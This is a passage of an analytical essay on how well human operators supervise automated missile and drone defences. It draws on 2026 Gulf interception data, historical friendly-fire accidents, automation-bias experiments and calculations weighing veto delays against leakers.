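| UAE, drones, to 8 March | 1,422 | 1,342 | 94% |
| Qatar, ballistic missiles, to 4 March | 101 | 98 | 97% |
| Qatar, drones, to 4 March | 39 | 24 | 62% |

The UAE detected almost three quarters of these ballistic missiles on the first day, and none landed on its territory that day. It intercepted all but five, which fell into the sea. The only missile that had landed by 4 March came later, when the UAE was detecting far fewer. Its success against drones also barely changed as the days went on. Qatar faced only 39 drones but missed more than a third of them. From these figures, it does not look as if crews failed because too many targets came at once.

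But these figures have serious limits. If the first day's 137 missiles had been evenly spread over 24 hours, one would have arrived every ten and a half minutes. They almost certainly came in groups, but a daily total does not show how many arrived in the same minute, which determines whether a defence is saturated. The percentages also depend on what counts as a success. Thirteen of the 189 missiles fired at the UAE had fallen into the sea by 4 March, and leaving them out raises the UAE's success rate from 93% to over 99%.

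CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the interception rates that some Gulf states reported at 80% to 90%, somewhat below Cicurel's estimate, and notes that the United States had not independently verified them. It was also unclear whether Gulf governments were counting missiles that American forces shot down. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia published only interceptions, so their rates cannot be calculated. After 9 March, the UAE stopped publishing interceptions and reported only detections. An expert told Breaking Defense that it may have done so for operational security, though a falling success rate would also have been a reason to stop.

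The defenders had advantages that they might not have in another war. Iran launched over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day but fewer than 30 a day in the second week. Cicurel attributes the drop to American and Israeli strikes on Iran's launchers. Iran also divided its fire among many countries. An attacker that kept its launchers and concentrated its fire on one country would put more pressure on a crew.

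### What got past the defences

Cicurel counts more than 180 hits by drones and more than 90 by ballistic missiles, and concludes that drones evaded interception more often. That is clearly true in Qatar's figures. Across the whole war, though, Iran fired 2.4 times as many drones as ballistic missiles, so by Cicurel's totals about 5% of the drones and 6% of the missiles hit something. Drones may have caused more hits mainly because Iran fired more of them.

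The deadliest single attack on American troops shows that the speed of a decision can matter little when nothing detects the weapon. On 1 March a drone hit a command centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. Army investigators found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected it and that no alarm had sounded, according to *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026), an ABC News report published by KTBB. The soldiers had just left their bunkers after an all-clear, and they heard an unfamiliar sound for about ten seconds before the explosion.

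The drone, a jet-powered version of the Shahed, dived vertically onto the building, according to Washington Post findings reported in News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). Military briefers told the families that its technology was "undetectable" at the time. Officers who had served at the port told the Associated Press that commanders had sent them there knowing the port lacked drone defences, as The Asian Age's *Iranian Drone Evaded Defences in Kuwait Strike That Killed 6 US Soldiers* reports. Both explanations may be partly right, but in either case a fully automatic weapon would have done no better, because it would have had no target.

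Poor detection in one attack also worsened detection in later ones. Iranian strikes damaged radars or communications at seven US military sites, including an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion. Cicurel thinks drones probably reached several of these radars because sensors designed to watch high altitudes cannot reliably see low-flying Shaheds. Each lost radar delayed warning of the next attack and left crews less time to decide. In this way, decision speed could become a problem in a long war even if it was not one at the beginning.

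As fewer ballistic missiles arrived in Israel, the share that hit populated areas rose from about 3% over the first two weeks to about 27% between 13 and 22 March. Cicurel attributes the increase mainly to cluster warheads, which scatter 24 to 80 small bombs over several miles. To be sure of stopping the bombs, a defender has to destroy the missile before it re-enters the atmosphere, and Israel has only one type of interceptor that can do this. Israeli officials reportedly acknowledged letting some of the small bombs fall because the bombs were less dangerous than large warheads and the interceptors were scarce.

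On 21 March Israeli crews tried several times to intercept two missiles with large warheads. Every attempt failed, and the missiles injured nearly 200 people in Dimona and Arad. Since the crews had time for repeated attempts, faster approval would probably not have prevented the strikes.

Merchant ships did worst, with 14 hits from the 26 known weapons that Iran fired at vessels in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. Destroyers can defend nearby ships, but Cicurel notes that they cannot continuously protect all commercial shipping.

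Coordination failed in a different way on 1 March, when Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American fighters during some of the heaviest Iranian fire. Cicurel describes airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, interceptors and incoming weapons. As in the Red Sea, telling friend from enemy took more effort than firing.

### Empty launchers and deliberate leakers

Unlike the ship with the slow operator in the earlier calculation, some Gulf states were short of interceptors. Cicurel estimates that by late March the UAE and Kuwait had used about 75% of their Patriot interceptors and Bahrain 87%, although these are guesses based on uncertain prewar stocks. Saudi Arabia had used only about 10% of its interceptors, so sharing them across the region might have helped more than quicker crews.

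Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reports that Gulf defenders had used at least 2,400 interceptors by 30 March. Iran had fired almost 1,200 ballistic missiles at them by then, so they used about two interceptors per missile. The true ratio is uncertain, partly because the official counts are incomplete and defenders may have fired some interceptors at drones. But a ratio of about two fits Cicurel's statement that air defence doctrine usually calls for several interceptors against one ballistic missile.

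The speed of decisions may have mattered here. If Gulf crews fired interceptors in pairs because they had no time for shoot-look-shoot, faster assessment could have made their stocks last longer. But they may have fired in pairs as a precaution, and it is not possible to tell which from the totals.

The shortage continued after the first phase of fighting. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but Iranian attacks later resumed, and by July they were again killing American troops. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* estimates that by then the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 THAAD interceptors. Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites a New York Times report that concern over interceptors was one reason President Trump shelved plans to escalate.

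Replacing them will take years. Lockheed Martin agreed in January 2026 to raise production of the main Patriot interceptor from 620 to 2,000 a year, but Cicurel expects the company to reach that rate only in the early 2030s.

US forces therefore stopped shooting at everything. According to an American official cited in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026), they were letting some missiles and drones through when they judged that the strike would not endanger American lives. For each engagement, someone has to decide what a missile will probably hit and whether stopping it is worth an interceptor. A system that automatically fired at every threat would use up the stock sooner. Software could make the choice, as Iron Dome's does, but only by following priorities that people had set in advance.

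In July, Iranian missiles killed three American service members at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said one missile had got through, while a Central Command spokesman said "a few". Trump blamed unnamed "other operators" at the base.

Turse's source says that Iran overwhelmed the defences with a mix of drones and ballistic missiles, some of which can be steered. Qasid Mahmoud, a retired Jordanian general, said the Iranians first fire simple missiles to distract the radar, then better ones that change their final target in the last 30 to 40 kilometres (Gokmen, 2026, *Advanced Iranian missile capacity poses ‘problem’ for US amid strikes on Gulf*). A 1,000-kilometre missile travelling at the 3.1 kilometres per second calculated earlier would cover that distance in about 10 to 13 seconds.

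Of all the leakers in these wars, the ones at the Jordanian base come closest to supporting the case for automation. A missile that changes course that late may make a decision to ignore it wrong, and leaves almost no time for a person to reconsider. But a missile that changes course is not necessarily cooperating with others, and an attacker needs only a schedule to follow a decoy attack with a better one. The general's account is also an outsider's interpretation of an attack that Central Command was still reviewing.

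### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

Ukraine has faced larger attacks over a longer period. CSIS counted about 5,500 weapons in October 2025, or roughly 170 drones and seven missiles a day. But according to CSIS's analysis of the Iran war, Russian launches have routinely reached 700 in a day, a level that Iran managed for perhaps the first two or three days of its war.

According to the same analysis, Ukraine's best interception rates are 80% to 90%, and it reaches them only when it has enough air defence weapons. At those rates, between about 550 and 1,100 drones and missiles would still have got through in October 2025. This range is illustrative and doesn't separate slow drones from fast ballistic missiles. But the link between interception rates and stocks suggests that Ukraine's biggest problem is often a shortage of air defence weapons.

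Lack of time is also a weaker explanation when the drones are slow. Many fly deep into Ukraine, so defenders can have a long warning if they detect them. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, helps by combining data from acoustic sensors, satellites and drones with reports that civilians submit through chatbots. According to McFeely and colleagues, Ukrainian Patriot batteries can also receive tracks of Russian aircraft from American and NATO systems and fire at the aircraft. Port Shuaiba had no comparable warning of the drone that hit it.

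If Russia's unconfirmed account of its February 2026 drone raid is true, that raid is the best candidate for a cooperative mass attack in these wars. Even then, the drones were slow enough that the defenders' main problem would have been how many drones there were.

### Who fired, a person or the computer?

High interception rates could mean that crews approved shots quickly enough, or equally that they let the computer fire on its own. If Gulf crews used Patriot's automatic mode in 2026, as American crews did against Scuds in 1991, the first day's good results would be evidence for human-supervised weapons and not for approving each shot. Little public information exists on which modes they used.

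Official explanations for leakers may also be biased. A commander can more easily blame new enemy technology or an ally's operators than admit that someone hesitated, and the computer logs that could show hesitation are usually secret. The Army's inquiry into Port Shuaiba recommended no discipline, and a wounded officer asked Congress for an outside investigation. Slow approvals may therefore have caused more leakers than anyone has admitted, although they cannot explain drones that no radar detected or missiles that commanders chose to let through.

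## How well do people supervise automated air defence?

Operators of an automated defence are there partly to stop it from firing at the wrong target. Public records of how well they do this consist mostly of failures, because an inquiry follows when a crew destroys a friendly jet or an airliner, while a shot that an operator held back rarely leaves a public record. Researchers can therefore use these records to study how supervision fails, but not to estimate how often it works.

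In three of the four best-documented accidents, people decided to fire. In the fourth, a computer fired after an officer gave an order he did not think of as an order to fire. In all four, the crews were mistaken about what was in front of them.

### Iran Air 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus, which had left Bandar Abbas a few minutes earlier, for an attacking F-14 fighter.

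A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis itself had worked properly. Its recordings showed a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, but sailors in the combat information center told the captain that the aircraft was descending toward the ship. One of them had also reported a military code. He had left his equipment pointed at the Bandar Abbas airport after the airliner took off, and had probably picked up the code from another plane on the ground there. Bandar Abbas was both a civilian and a military airfield.

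Fogarty's team blamed stress and what it called "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously bend new information to fit what they expect. The crew's displays made this easier. The system had the aircraft's correct height, but the large screens did not show it, so during a gunfight somebody had to read changing numbers on a smaller display and work out whether they were going up or down.

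The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He also had reason to hold fire, because the aircraft's height and civilian code both suggested it was an airliner. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later said he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

A simple automatic rule might have done better than this crew. The hypothetical rule in the discussion of Aegis permits fire only at tracks that are low and very fast, and the airliner was too high and too slow to meet it. But a captain who feared an attack by F-14s would have written a broader rule, which might have covered the airliner.

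### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence report *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

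The first error was in Patriot's software, which compares a track's movement with stored descriptions of known threats. A jet descending toward its base matched the description of an anti-radiation missile. The British board of inquiry thought that description was too broad because it covered missile types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

The information was also poor. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had failed. The aviation news service FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the inquiry suspected a loss of power that the jet's crew could not see. FlightGlobal also reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of a problem with its communications equipment. This appears to mean that the battery was working without its normal links to other units, not that the computer fired on its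 own.

It is harder to say that the operators made an error. They followed their self-defence rules, and the board of inquiry listed those rules, the firing doctrine and the training among the causes. They had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it. But the track looked like a missile, there was no reply to the friend-or-foe signal, and it seemed to be heading for their own radar, so they had little reason to wait.

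After this accident, commanders ordered launchers to standby, but that precaution failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley reports that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order let the first available launcher fire. When the interceptor's seeker switched on, it found no missile, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

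The false track was a machine error, but the director also made a mistake because he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Nobody had chosen the F-18 as a target, and Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired at it.

An Army board of inquiry decided that the evidence was good enough to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The evidence may well have been on their screens, but they had learned to trust the system's classification and so had no reason to look for signs that it was wrong.

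The two accidents made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the main phase of the war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which works out to two out of eleven. The other nine match the count by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, which credited Patriot with shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth, as MIT Technology Review reports.

According to SpaceNews, the board called this a substantial success but also concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the inability to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise".

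### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

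The captain decided to fire these missiles because he believed the jets were Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles, which had been flying at the strike group that night. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). No public account suggests that the computer launched the missiles without an order.

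Faulty equipment helped mislead him. The ship's friend-or-foe system had been failing intermittently, and its data link with the aircraft had dropped out for about three hours earlier in the evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was also having problems, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The sailors on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system was broken, so an F/A-18 that gave no reply looked like an enemy, though a missing reply should have meant little that night.

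The crew also mistakenly believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and they left the two F/A-18s marked as unknown. The carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had not taken part in planning that night's air strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

Unlike the Patriot operators in 2003, these sailors had time and reason to stop the shot. Investigators found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", Task & Purpose reports. After the first launch, the strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks where others had reported a cruise missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer serving as battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire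 for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that calls for a ceasefire went unheard or ignored.

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the accident to too little joint training and cohesion in the strike group and to sailors who did not speak up. It leaves out the faulty equipment, which the investigation itself treats at length. A reader of the summary alone would conclude that the equipment had worked and people were at fault. But an officer who briefed reporters said that the friend-or-foe problem existed "across the board" and not only on the cruiser, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis.

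### Friendly fire in the 2026 war

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in a friendly-fire incident on the morning of 2 March 2026 (still 1 March in Washington), during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a statement in which US Central Command called the shootdown a mistake and said Kuwait had acknowledged it. The cause was still under investigation.

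The statement does not identify the weapon, the mode it was in or who gave the order, so nobody outside the inquiry can tell how far the machine, the crew or poor information was to blame. Three losses in one incident suggest that the error lasted longer than a single shot. It is not known whether one crew made the same mistake three times or several crews relied on the same faulty information.

An F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026 may also have been shot down by friendly fire. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that investigators were considering friendly fire, possibly a missile from another American fighter, but had not ruled out enemy fire or mechanical failure.

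### What Hawley found in the Patriot crews

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army asked its research laboratory to study how Patriot crews worked with the system. Hawley, who did much of the work, was not surprised by the accidents, having warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against using automatic mode in the way the Army then did. A technical specialist on the official inquiry later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. That quote comes from Hawley himself, but others who studied the accidents independently identified many of the same weaknesses.

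The general who asked for the study described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people cannot stay alert through long periods when nothing unusual happens, and that armies should not plan as if they could. Operators also learn to skip checks after months of correct results. When something goes wrong, they are slow to notice it and need time to understand the problem before they can act sensibly.

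Months of quiet prepare operators badly for an attack. Suppose a radar sees 10,000 friendly aircraft for every ten enemy missiles, and the software recognises every missile but mistakes one aircraft in a thousand for a missile. It will raise ten true alarms and ten false ones. An operator could watch it label hundreds of aircraft correctly and conclude that it is almost perfect, but there would still be an even chance that the next "missile" it reported was a friendly aircraft. The software's overall accuracy, 99.9% here, is therefore the wrong basis for trusting its alarms.

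Poor training made supervision worse. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people, believing that an automated system needs less human skill. The inquiry into the 2003 accidents criticised training that relied on "rote drills". Crews qualified for duty by carrying out procedures correctly, but had little practice judging ambiguous tracks. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of engagements had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skill at keeping track of other aircraft had deteriorated.

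Hawley thinks crews need more training when a system is automated. An operator who aims and fires by hand learns how the weapon works by using it. A supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and can intervene sensibly only if he understands how the software reaches its conclusions. He must also be able to take over in rare, confusing situations that he never gets to practise on routine duty. Hawley concludes that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully autonomous.

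The Army added checks to the chain of command for firing, told trainees that the system could be wrong and showed them how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became experts, and that the same kinds of mistakes still turned up in tests whenever events departed from the script. His evidence comes from decades of closely observing one system, with no comparison group of better-trained crews, so it is stronger on what went wrong than on how much extra training would have prevented it.

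### Experiments on automation bias

Unlike accident inquiries, laboratory studies can compare people who do the same task with and without a machine's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simple simulated flying task. Some had only gauges, while others also had an automated aid that was usually right and warned them of events on the gauges. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although their gauges contradicted it.

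In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested people in a situation closer to combat. Participants briefly saw images of possible drone targets, judged whether they were enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants changed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

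Neither experiment tested trained air defence crews, and Holbrook's robot was far worse than real missile defence software. Holbrook's participants would have done better to ignore the robot, whereas a Patriot operator who ignored the computer would usually be wrong. Experience with the technology may also matter. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject a machine's advice, those who knew a little relied on it too heavily, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

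Automation bias is hard to train away because following the machine is often reasonable. Suppose the software classifies 95% of tracks correctly, the operator alone would get 70% right in the time available, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of every 100 tracks, they would disagree on an average of 32, and the software would be right on 28.5 of those. An operator who overrode the software at every disagreement would be wrong about eight times out of nine.

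Time pressure shifts this calculation further in the machine's favour, because haste makes the operator less accurate but does not affect the software. Supervision becomes useful when the operator knows something the software does not, such as a flight schedule, a fault in a friend-or-foe set or a radio message. The crew of the Gettysburg could have had all three, but the information did not reach the person deciding. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had almost no information beyond what the computer showed them.

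### Has supervision already become nominal?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who compiled the catalogue of 28 air defence systems, argue from cases like these that human control over air defences has become meaningless in some situations (*Meaning-less Human Control*, Centre for War Studies, University of Southern Denmark, 2021).

Bode and Watts argue that air defence systems work so fast, and the tasks are so complex, that the operator cannot deliberate before the weapon fires. They also argue that, over decades, each new automatic function took a little more away from the operator, whose job went from controlling the weapon to watching it. They describe the resulting role as "minimal but impossibly complex", because the supervisor does almost nothing most of the time and then has to understand everything at once.

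Bode and Watts also think that these systems have set a standard without anyone agreeing to it. Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and many treat air defences as an unproblematic example of weapons under human control. But by using these systems, armed forces have made it seem normal for an operator to contribute very little. Bode and Watts propose that control should count as real only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it fails, know enough about the situation around them, and can question the machine's choice.

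The operators in the Tornado case probably did not meet any of these conditions. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not meet the first, since he did not realise what his order would do. But the argument fits some other evidence less well. The captain of the Vincennes had several minutes and a system that was giving him correct information. On the Gettysburg, too, people had enough time, and a person gave the order. Both accidents support Bode and Watts's point about knowing the situation, but not the idea that speed made control impossible.

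Besides Iran Air 655 and Patriot, Bode and Watts examine the airliners that surface-to-air missiles destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. All of these cases are failures, so they can't show how often supervision succeeds. Iran said that in 2020 an operator had mistaken the Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile. If so, a person still chose the target, and the case is poor evidence that automation has taken that choice away from people.

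Supporters of supervised systems can point to the deaths caused when missiles get through. In May 1987, a year before the Vincennes accident, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Gulf. The crew did not shoot back, the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In February 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A Patriot battery had failed to engage it because the battery's timing software had drifted after running for many hours. Patriot had eight or nine successes in 2003, but its two accidents killed three people.

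People also shoot at their own side without automation. In 2003 a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, but killed nobody (U.S. Army, 2004). If another American fighter did shoot down the F-16 near Hormuz in 2026, that would be another example. An American official quoted by The Daily Beast said near misses between friendly forces had been common there, because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to shoot them down and "it's hard to tell what's what".

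These replies show that automated defences can save more lives than they take, but not that their crews supervised them well. The Defense Science Board both praised Patriot's results and asked for a larger role for its operators. To determine how much supervisors contribute, researchers would need to know how often operators stopped bad shots and how often they stopped good ones. Armed forces have not published either number.

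### When a fault repeats itself

Scharre's idea of damage potential covers a danger that average error rates miss. A person who misjudges a target usually makes one mistake, and someone else in the same position might have judged differently. Faulty software repeats its mistake whenever the same conditions occur, and so does every other copy of it.

In the Gettysburg accident, almost five minutes passed without an order to stop, although someone had reported the mistake over the radio. The ship fired two missiles in that time. An automatic system that fired every ten seconds at targets fitting its rules could have launched about 30, if it had that many targets and interceptors. The ship's friend-or-foe problem also affected other ships with Aegis, so a fleet that identified enemies by a missing friend-or-foe signal might have made the same mistake in several places at once.

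People can repeat errors as well. The Gettysburg's crew fired at a second jet about a minute after the first because they still wrongly believed cruise missiles were approaching. Requiring approval for each shot gives someone a chance to stop the error from being repeated, as may have happened with the third F/A-18. But if the same person approves each shot based on the same mistaken belief, the approvals are not independent checks.

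A mass attack would make a repeating fault harder to notice. An unexpected launch alarms the crew on a quiet day, but when they expect the system to fire twelve interceptors in a minute, a thirteenth aimed at an airliner looks like another expected launch. The operator may learn of the mistake only from the radio or when the target disappears.

### How a mistaken shot could escalate a crisis

A mistake during a war tends to hurt one's own side, and allies have strong reasons to forgive it. After Kuwait shot down the three F-15Es, Central Command thanked Kuwaiti forces for their help. In a peacetime standoff, the victim is more likely to belong to a neutral country or to the opponent. Iran treated the destruction of Flight 655 as deliberate and took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled the case only in 1996.

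Scharre is particularly worried about an exchange of fire between automatic systems on both sides. He compares it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down and up again within minutes. For example, a destroyer's automatic defence might shoot down a rival's patrol aircraft because of a false track. The rival's nearby ships might then detect the launch and fire, perhaps also under pre-set rules. Each system would operate as its crew had set it to, and the captains would learn of the battle only afterwards. Stock exchanges responded to such crashes by introducing automatic trading halts, but two hostile navies have no common authority that could pause them both.

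A small version of this happened between friendly forces in the 2003 war. An F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, reportedly after the battery's radar had locked on to it. The pilot had to guess whether he was about to become a target, and his decision to fire was enough to complete the loop.

Some features of missile defence reduce the risk. A defensive weapon fires at things that come near it, and an interceptor that misses usually does not hit a city. The opponent also loses at most a few aircraft, which is easier to overlook than an air strike on its territory. Holding fire can also endanger peace, because losing a destroyer and its crew would put a government under far more pressure to retaliate than losing a patrol plane.

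Uncertainty about who fired makes any of these situations worse. The Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026) reports that when the F-15Es went down over Kuwait, Iranian state television claimed Iran had targeted one of them. After the F-16 crash near Hormuz, Iran denied responsibility and said its intelligence pointed to the Americans. A government that believed a false account could retaliate for an attack that never happened.

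The consequences of a mistaken attack also depend heavily on whether the injured side accepts that it was a mistake. The United States accepted Iraq's explanation that its pilot had hit the Stark by accident, and the attack did not lead to war. A navy whose computer had fired without an order might find it harder to convince an opponent, because the best proof would be the system's logs and firing rules, which navies normally keep secret.

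## Can supervision be made to work at the speed of a cooperative attack?

Operators can probably supervise a defence against slow drones that arrive together, because they have minutes to react. Against fast missiles they have seconds, so they have to exert most of their influence before the attack. Public tests in 2025 and 2026 mostly used small drones or simulated planning, so the case for each option against fast missiles that adapt in flight rests largely on arithmetic and past accidents.

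### Approving a whole group at once

Under group approval, the operator judges only whether the tracks on the screen are an attack. In the earlier calculation, a single 6-second approval let a ship fire twice at each of twelve fast missiles. The operator relies on the software to put the right tracks in the group. Simple grouping software already exists. Chess Dynamics, a British maker of naval sensors, told the magazine European Security & Defence in 2024 that its systems had put "detect and track" boxes around swarms of seven or eight drones in tests. The company's claim does not show how the software would treat a friendly helicopter nearby.

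In a planned salvo, the group hardly changes after the operator approves it, but cooperative missiles can split up or change targets. Suppose an operator approves twelve tracks, four of them turn toward another ship, and a returning fighter then joins the course of the other eight. If the approval covers whatever the software counts as the group, the system may fire at a fighter the operator never looked at. If it covers only tracks that stay together, the operator has to approve the four again and loses another 6 seconds. A missile that turns is still dangerous, so a sensible compromise would keep the approval for tracks that leave the group and require a new one for tracks that join it.

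Drone operators sometimes supervise an attack through several separate decisions. In a system that War on the Rocks describes from Scharre's reporting, a person draws the area in which the drones may search, confirms each target they find, and then accepts the plan of attack. A ship's crew facing fast missiles could draw the area in advance, but would have to confirm the targets and accept the plan in a single decision.

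Group approval also lets one false belief cause several shots. The captain of the Gettysburg thought cruise missiles were coming, and his ship fired at two F/A-18s but held fire on a third. A single group approval based on that belief would have covered all three aircraft.

### Letting the system fire unless someone stops it

An operator on the loop has to spot the exception. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) compared this arrangement with having the operator approve each action when hypersonic weapons leave very little time, and wrote that their questions did not yet have clear answers. Their "on the loop" operator controls only how the automation plans its work, whereas the usual definition also includes a veto.

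Ukraine has a system of this kind for use against drones, the Octopus interceptor. According to an opinion article published by The Cipher Brief in 2026, this drone can detect and destroy Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception. The article argues that in a saturation attack, waiting for human approval each time can lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. It gives no figures for successes or mistakes. Ukraine is an easier place to try this than the Gulf, because airliners have not flown over the country since 2022.

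Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, also said he would like systems that identify a threat and then automatically choose the interceptor or jammer, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He expects his command will have to test the limits of this kind of automation, but he thought it more important to add sensors, intelligence and people. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Michael Hiatt expects people to begin in the loop and end up outside it, a change that would profit his company, Epirus, which makes microwave weapons against drones.

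Critics reply that an operator who has no time to use a veto is not supervising. Bode and Watts write that air defence operators are "unintentionally, set up to fail", and that stricter training is necessary but not enough. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a Cipher Brief article by a writer who favours faster automation, also asks whether the human in the loop has "quietly become a fiction". It argues mainly from cyber defence and concedes that the question is harder where weapons kill people.

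The two sides disagree more about whether decisions made beforehand count as control than about what an operator can do in five seconds. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that it is sometimes permissible for armed forces to use systems that select and engage targets with no human oversight at that moment. Bode and Watts give more weight to what the operator can do at the moment of use than to control at earlier stages, such as research and development.

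The critics are right that an operator's veto may stop only the shots after the first, as Scharre and Horowitz concede. The operator can even make the defence less safe if commanders approve looser firing rules because they expect the operator to catch errors.

### What a veto prevents and what it costs

Suppose a ship faces 100 cooperative missile attacks, with three friendly aircraft in range each time, and its software wrongly classes 1% of friendly tracks as hostile. If the ship fires automatically, it will wrongly engage three of the 300 friendly tracks on average. If an operator can veto each engagement and catches half of the mistakes, the average falls to 1.5.

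How much supervision weakens the defence depends on how long the system waits for the operator. The other numbers, such as each interceptor's 70% chance of success, are the same as in the earlier calculation. A machine that needs 3 seconds before each shot has time for two rounds of firing. If it waits another 3 seconds for a veto, it still has time for two, but if it waits 5, the total delay is 8 seconds and it has time for only one.

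| What the system does | Rounds of firing | Wrong engagements | Interceptors used | Leakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires after 3 seconds with no veto | 2 | 3 | 1,560 | 108 |
| Waits 3 more seconds before every shot | 2 | 1.5 | 1,560 | 108 |
| Waits 5 more seconds, then fires one interceptor at each missile | 1 | 1.5 | 1,200 | 360 |
| Waits 5 more seconds, then fires two at each missile | 1 | 1.5 | 2,400 | 108 |
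| Waits 12 more seconds before the first shot only | 2 | 1.5 | 1,560 | 108 |

The totals are averages over the 100 attacks and leave out interceptors fired at friendly aircraft. Waiting 5 seconds before every shot prevents 1.5 wrong engagements but results in 252 more leakers or the use of 840 more interceptors. Atkinson and Kress put the price of an interceptor at $2 million to $10 million, so the 840 would cost between $1.7 billion and $8.4 billion.

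The arrangement in the last row avoids most of that loss by not repeating the delay. An operator who has already had a chance to object to a target does not need another before the second shot, so the system can give the operator 12 seconds at the start, fire again quickly if the first interceptor misses, and keep both rounds. The drawback is a smaller margin for error, because the first interceptors would meet the missiles 7 kilometres from the ship instead of about 12.

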